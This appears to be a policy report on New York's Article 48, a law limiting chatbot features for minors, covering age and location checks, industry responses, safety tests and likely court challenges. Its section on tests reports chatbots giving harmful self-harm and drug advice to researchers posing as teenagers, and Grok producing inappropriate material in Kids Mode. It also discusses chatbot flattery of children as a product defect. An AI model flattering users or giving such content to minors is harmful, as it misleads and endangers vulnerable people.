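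A company that barred minors wouldn't need a teenage product, but it would still need age checks, and an "adults only" line in the terms of service isn't one. Barring minors would also take away lawful uses such as help with chemistry, and some children would lie about their age or go elsewhere. These drawbacks would be serious for a general assistant used by millions of pupils, but barring minors may be the only realistic option for an app that sells romantic companions.

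The company could instead remove the unsafe features nationwide for anyone it hasn't determined to be an adult. This is the safest option legally, because it works even if the company gets a user's location wrong, but it is also the most disruptive for adults. A woman in Ohio who wants the chatbot to remember her knee injury would have to pass an age check, and might cancel her subscription rather than take one. Age prediction would reduce the disruption by clearing many adults without a selfie, provided that New York accepts the method.

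OpenAI's easiest course is probably to tighten the limits on romance, claimed roles and flattery in its existing teenage version nationwide, and to turn off the memory and Health features only in New York, where keeping them is legally risky. It would also have to place New Yorkers of uncertain age in the restricted version. None of this requires a new model, and the company could undo the New York settings if the legislature changed the rules.

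### How would a company know that a user is in New York?

A company can usually make a good guess at a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial databases that match these addresses to places are very reliable for countries but less so for states, especially near a border. A phone gives a more precise location through GPS and nearby Wi-Fi networks, but only if the user grants permission.

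Mistakes happen in several ordinary ways:

- A mobile network may route a phone in Staten Island through equipment in New Jersey.
- A company network may make an employee in Manhattan look as if he is in Chicago.
- A virtual private network, or VPN, sends traffic through a server that the user chooses, so a teenager in Queens can appear to be in Denver.
- A passenger can open a chat in Newark and continue it after the train reaches Penn Station.

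Section 1805 of the New York State Senate's final print applies according to the user's physical location, so a teenager in Queens is still protected when she uses a VPN. The text requires actual knowledge of her age but not of her location. A company could therefore break the law without realising she was in New York, though a judge would have good reason to impose a small penalty if the company had made a serious effort to find out where she was.

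Billing addresses help only a little, because they identify a subscriber who lives in Rochester but miss a visitor from Pennsylvania, and many teenagers use free accounts. A careful company would combine several signals and apply the New York rules when they disagree. If the IP address points to New Jersey and the phone's time zone and language don't help, the company could ask for the phone's location or use the strict mode.

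New York's sports-betting apps show that tighter location checks are possible. They must confirm that a customer is in the state before accepting a bet, and they commonly combine phone location with tools that detect VPNs. But bettors want to prove they are in New York, while chatbot users who want the unrestricted version have a reason to appear to be elsewhere. They may also object to sharing their exact location with a chatbot they use for homework.

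OpenAI already varies its product by location. Persona may ask users in Italy for both a selfie and an ID, saved memories may be off by default for teenagers in some regions, and Health records are available only in the United States. These are mostly differences between countries, so they don't prove that OpenAI can reliably distinguish a user in Jersey City from one in Manhattan.

### Where the other companies stand

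Character.AI has come closest to barring minors. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. It let them keep using the platform for other activities, including "Stories", in which they choose what happens next in an AI-written plot. It said it would identify minors by combining its own age model with outside tools such as Persona.

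The change removed the feature most likely to violate New York's law. Stories may still count as a covered AI companion if they adapt continuously to what a child types, but they carry less legal risk than a character who claims to love the reader. The company still faced legal trouble over its earlier conduct. Kentucky sued in January 2026, the same month the company agreed to settle the Garcia case.

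Meta made a narrower change. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would temporarily lose access to its AI characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls. The pause covered users who had given a teenage birth date and those Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant, which would still have to meet New York's rules on opinions, memory and flattery.

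Anthropic and the companion app Replika have relied on adults-only policies. Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18, and in late 2025 it described software that looks for signs of a minor in conversations so that staff can review and close the account. This goes further than stating an age limit, but it doesn't establish that the remaining users are adults. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because it had lacked effective age checks even though it officially excluded minors.

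Google, Snap and xAI have let teenagers use their chatbots. Google has also offered Gemini to children under 13 with a parent's permission. Snap has let parents stop its My AI chatbot from answering their children. xAI has offered a Kids Mode for Grok, which a family has to turn on. New York's law requires restrictions to stay on until the company establishes that the user is an adult, so an optional children's mode would not be enough.

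### Do teenage protections work?

The available tests give reason to doubt the companies' safeguards, but most are older than the products New York will regulate. *Fake Friend*, an August 2025 report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes ChatGPT conversations in which the group's researchers posed as 13-year-olds. The researchers also sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

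That result shows that the underlying model could produce dangerous advice. It is weaker evidence about teenage accounts, because the developer interface lacks some of ChatGPT's protections and OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls, age prediction or ChatGPT for Teens. The researchers also chose difficult prompts, so the 53% doesn't measure how often ordinary teenage conversations were harmful.

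Researchers from ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two other advocacy groups, tested Character.AI before it ended open-ended chat for minors. Adults used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The test was closer to real use than tests with single prompts are, but the groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful. The result doesn't show how well the company's later policy works, which depends on how many minors get past the age check.

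Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenage test accounts between November 2025 and January 2026 and reported that it produced inappropriate material even with Kids Mode on. It also found that the app didn't ask users to prove their age, so a child could leave the mode off. The group published a risk rating rather than an error rate, and xAI may have changed the product since. Common Sense Media isn't a neutral judge because it helped develop New York's law, but anyone can check whether an app asks for age.

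No published independent test of ChatGPT for Teens with comparable numbers had surfaced by early December 2026. OpenAI has begun including under-18 evaluations in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The evaluations cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Good scores on them would be useful evidence on paragraphs (i) and (l), but wouldn't show whether the chatbot gives opinions, flatters a pupil or remembers a divorce mentioned four days earlier.

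A test for New York would need to start with the age check. Researchers could open accounts for teenagers and adults of known ages, use them normally for several weeks, and count how many get the wrong version of the chatbot. They could then hold the same long conversations in the teenage and adult versions, return the next day, and see what the chatbot remembers. If 5% of minors reach the adult version and the teenage version breaks a rule in 2% of conversations, improving only the teenage version would leave that 5% without its protections.

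## Could a court or the federal government block enforcement?

A federal court could block parts of Article 48, most likely the bans on flattery and personal opinions, but probably wouldn't block the whole law. The federal government has less power to stop it. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws can't cancel a state statute, and Congress hasn't passed a bill that would.

### Who has sued so far?

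No lawsuit over Article 48 had surfaced by early December 2026, and no trade group had publicly promised one. The most likely challenger is NetChoice, a trade association that regularly sues states over internet laws and whose members include Google and Meta. On 13 November it sued New York over a different law, which requires warning labels on social media platforms with potentially addictive features (CNA, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*, 2026). NetChoice announced that suit on its website (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026), where its list of cases included none over Article 48.

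A second NetChoice case could affect chatbots indirectly. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) reported that the group wants a federal judge to block the SAFE for Kids rules on personalized feeds and overnight alerts. If the judge also blocked the age-check methods that Article 48 borrows from those rules, chatbot companies would have to meet the interim standards in section 1804 instead. A ruling that covered only feeds and alerts might not affect the age-check methods.

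CCIA, which has joined NetChoice in suits against Florida and Texas, asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill but has not announced a lawsuit. The Business Council warned in its May memo that mandatory age checks raised "serious constitutional, privacy, and security concerns".

The US Justice Department doesn't appear to have acted against Article 48 either. It has intervened against two other states' laws, both times in support of Elon Musk's company xAI. In April it joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems (Axios, 2026, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*). In August it backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photos (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

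### How long can a company wait to sue?

A company that wants protection before the law takes effect would sue Attorney General James in federal court and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. The judge would consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and how an injunction would affect the state and the public.

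xAI lost its bid for such an order in Minnesota largely because it waited too long. It asked for relief nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before the law took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge refused an emergency order in July and a preliminary injunction in September, and xAI has appealed. The ruling was mainly about delay, so it is weak evidence on whether the ban violates free speech. But the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported.

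Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the ruling because courts have long treated even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable. A New York judge might agree, but the federal appeals court that covers New York held in a 1985 trademark case that a ten-week delay weakened a claim of urgent harm. Ten weeks from the signing of Article 48 is 6 January.

The uncertain start date gives companies some excuse for waiting. A judge might not want to rule in December on a law that the legislature could amend in January. A company could also wait for James to sue and then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional, but it would risk penalties in the meantime.

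### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech, so the challenger would first argue that chatbot replies are speech. No appeals court has settled whether they are.

The best-known ruling is the May 2025 decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenager's death. When the company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled, so no higher court will review either point.

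FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects communication with a chatbot "even when software generates the specific response". It made the argument about another New York bill, S 5668, which would let the state fine chatbot providers when misleading or harmful replies cause demonstrable harm.

The state could answer that a chatbot has no message of its own and that nobody at the company chose the words "I missed you". That is a fair point about the speaker, but listeners also have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court has protected that right since the 1960s, including for foreign mail whose senders had no First Amendment rights. A student who asks a chatbot to explain the case for abolishing the monarchy receives ideas, whoever or whatever wrote them. A judge would therefore probably assume that the First Amendment protects at least some chatbot replies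 and then consider how closely to examine the law.

### Does the law regulate content or design?

A law that restricts speech based on its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail this test. A law that restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces *intermediate scrutiny*, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the law regulates only a product or conduct, the state usually needs only a rational reason for it.

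The law looks content-based. Article 48 calls its twelve targets "design features", but it defines nine of them by the outputs a chatbot generates, and a judge has to read a reply to decide whether it is flattery or an opinion.

The state's best reply is that the law regulates how a product behaves toward a child, not which subjects it may discuss. A chatbot can discuss religion, war or the child's poem as long as it doesn't pose as a friend. The Supreme Court also held in a 2022 case about billboards in Austin that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it.

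That reply works better for paragraphs (f) and (g) than for the bans on opinions and flattery. Paragraph (f) limits the use of old personal information. Paragraph (g) concerns deception about a product, and states may ban misleading commercial speech. The bans on opinions and flattery depend almost entirely on what the chatbot writes.

Recent rulings on other laws point the same way:

- In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California mostly refused to block that state's limits on addictive feeds for minors, partly because an algorithm that merely follows a user's habits may express nothing. It did block a rule about showing "like" counts, which it treated as content-based.
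- In November 2025 the federal appeals court for Florida let that state enforce limits on young people's social media accounts during an appeal. It thought the law was probably content-neutral and would pass intermediate scrutiny.
- In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana blocked a law on political deepfakes for the plaintiffs who had sued. The judge found that it restricted speech by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

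These cases suggest that New York could more easily defend a limit on memory than a ban on compliments, but none is a close match. The first two laws didn't forbid particular sentences, and the Montana plaintiffs were people who used AI to make their own political flyers.

### The test applied to self-harm and to flattery

The ban on promoting suicide and self-harm has a good chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. Saving children's lives is clearly a compelling state interest, and a reply that gives a 14-year-old instructions for hurting herself has very little value as speech. The ban also allows chatbots to explain the warning signs of suicide or discuss *Romeo and Juliet*.

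Its wording still has a weak point. In 2014, in the case of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves, Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. Paragraph (i) covers both replies that "facilitate" self-harm and replies that contain "endorsement or promotion" of it. The endorsement and promotion wording is more open to challenge, particularly when the user is an adult who hasn't taken an age check. New York can answer that the Minnesota case involved adults and a criminal statute, while Article 48 protects children and places no limits on adults who prove their age.

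The flattery ban is more vulnerable to a court challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that a state can't create new categories of speech that are unprotected for children, and it required proof that the games caused harm, not just a correlation. Flattery such as "You have a real gift" is much milder than the games in that case.

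New York would argue that it wants to prevent children from becoming emotionally dependent on software. A judge might accept that interest as compelling and still find the ban too broad, because paragraph (d) covers even a single compliment that makes nobody dependent. The challenger could point to narrower rules, such as California's "reasonable measures" standard or the flattery clause in New York's own January draft. It could also argue that the ban discriminates by viewpoint, since paragraph (d) forbids undeserved praise but not undeserved criticism.

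The state's strongest defence is to present sycophancy as a defect in a commercial product. It could argue that a company that trains a chatbot to praise every essay is giving children false information about their work to keep customers. If a judge accepted that view and applied intermediate scrutiny, the ban could survive, especially if James had first clarified it by regulation, but under strict scrutiny it would probably be struck down.

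### What *Paxton* changed for age checks

In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The court voted six to three to apply intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep such material from children and that the age check burdened adults only incidentally. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

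*Paxton* helps New York most with paragraph (l), on sexually explicit content. Even there, the case isn't a perfect match, because Article 48 takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal child pornography law and makes no exception for works with serious literary value.

*Paxton* helps the state much less with the other features. Its reasoning depends on minors having no right to see the material behind the age check. Minors generally do have a right to hear opinions and compliments, so a challenger would argue that New York is making adults prove their age to receive speech that is lawful even for children. The state could answer that an adult who refuses the check can still use most of the chatbot, whereas a Texan who refuses loses access to the whole website. That makes the burden on adults lighter, but minors would still generally have a right to the speech behind the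 check, unlike in *Paxton*.

### Other constitutional and federal-law claims

**Vagueness.** A law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. The earlier doubts about where friendliness becomes flattery would support a vagueness challenge, and courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech. New York's best reply is that Article 48 imposes civil penalties on businesses, which can take legal advice, and that most of its terms have a clear core meaning. For example, "don't tell your mother" clearly encourages secrecy. Clarifying rules from James would strengthen that defence more than a promise to enforce the law sensibly, which she or a successor could abandon.

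**Burdens on other states' commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that states can't discriminate against outside businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. In 1997 a federal judge in Manhattan used this principle to block a New York law on online material harmful to minors, because a website then had no practical way to keep New Yorkers out. CCIA told Hochul that rules on digital services within one state "can have a significant, nationwide impact" on its members.

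The claim has become harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Article 48 applies only to users physically in New York and treats a California company like a local one. Location checks are also far better than they were in 1997. CCIA weakened the claim of discrimination by warning in its letter that the law could put New York's AI companies at a disadvantage. A company would have to show that the cost of locating New Yorkers clearly exceeds the benefit to children, which judges rarely find.

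**Section 230**, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a parent usually can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create. A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user's prompt produced the reply. The state would answer that the company's model, not another person, composed a message like "I missed you all day" to a child.

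The state has the stronger argument for most replies. Section 230 could matter when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. It could also matter when one user writes a character for others to talk to, though the company's model would still write the character's replies.

### The executive order and the Justice Department

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the task force started work in January 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The Justice Department's founding memo says the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The memo lists unconstitutional regulation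 of interstate commerce as one ground for a challenge.

The order gives child safety special treatment only where it directs the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws. The advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state protections for children. That exception doesn't apply to the task force and can't bind Congress. A lawsuit against Article 48 would therefore be consistent with the text of the order, though awkward for an administration that says it wants to leave child safety to the states.

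The order doesn't make Article 48 invalid. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when it comes from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. EPIC, a privacy group, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reports that the group has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning not to.

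The Colorado case shows that the Justice Department can help stop enforcement of a state AI law without winning in court. After the department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

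The federal government has less reason to challenge New York's law than Colorado's. The executive order specifically criticized Colorado's law, and the Justice Department argued that the law's exemption for AI systems that increase diversity violates equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Article 48 contains no similar exemption. The department would more likely support a company's case, as it did in Minnesota. That would add weight to the company's arguments but wouldn't change the constitutional test.

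### Could Congress override the law?

Congress could end enforcement with one sentence in a federal statute. It had not done so by early December 2026, although members and the White House had discussed several ways:

| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do to state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, June | Bar laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Not law |
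| White House talks with Congress, June | Block state AI laws in exchange for federal online safety laws and age checks | No deal enacted |
| Senate draft, September | Override state AI laws while creating a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Not law |

The House draft might not cover Article 48, judging by the wording quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. New York regulates what a finished chatbot does with its users, not how a company develops a model. A company would argue that it can't remove flattery without changing the model's training. The draft would bar states from enforcing the laws it covers as well as writing them, so if it did cover Article 48, James would probably have to stop enforcing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group thought the plan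 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The White House offer would give children's advocates something in return for preempting state AI laws. In *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Stan (2026) listed the Kids Online Safety Act among the bills under discussion and reported that free-speech groups objected. The Senate version (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) may be the broadest, but its effect on chatbot laws would depend on its exceptions.

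Congress has also considered rules specifically for children. A Senate committee scheduled votes for 5 August on the Kids Online Safety Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, according to a letter in which CCIA (2026) opposed all three. None had become law by early December. If one did, its effect on New York's law would depend on whether it set a minimum standard that states could exceed or a single national rule.

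Congress looks unlikely to override the law soon. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026 CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. Pending bills expire when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, two days after Article 48's enacted start date, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' midterm gains to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. Congressional leaders could also attach an override to a large spending or defence bill, which would give New York little warning.

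### What would survive if some features fell?

Article 48 has a severability clause. The clause, in Section 2 of the New York State Senate's final print, provides that a judgment against any "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" should not affect the rest. Each unsafe feature has its own lettered paragraph, so a judge could remove one without rewriting the others.

| If a court struck down | What would probably remain |
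|---|---|
| Flattery (d) | The other eleven paragraphs, with the same age checks and penalties |
| Opinions, flattery and unprompted emotional content (c, d, e) | Nine paragraphs, including those on self-harm, secrecy and sexual content |
| The age-check condition in section 1801 | All twelve paragraphs, but only for users the company actually knows are minors |
| The whole definition of unsafe features | Almost nothing, since the law would have no features to ban |

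The clause is strong evidence of what the legislature wanted, but it doesn't fully bind a judge. New York courts ask whether lawmakers would have wanted the rest of the law to stay in force without the part struck down. Lawmakers surely would have wanted to keep the ban on promoting suicide even if a court struck down the ban on flattery.

Losing the age-check condition would weaken the law more than losing anything else except the whole definition, because companies would again benefit from never asking about age.

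An injunction might also protect only some companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal judges should generally limit injunctions to the parties that sued, and the Montana judge did so. If NetChoice won an order for its members, James could still enforce the same paragraphs against a small companion app outside the group. That app could cite NetChoice's win in its defence, but would have to pay lawyers to do so.

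James can reduce the constitutional risk by choosing her first case carefully. A company whose chatbot told children to starve themselves would have trouble persuading a judge that the law punishes harmless conversation. The industry would rather challenge the law in a case about milder conduct, such as a chatbot overpraising a poem.
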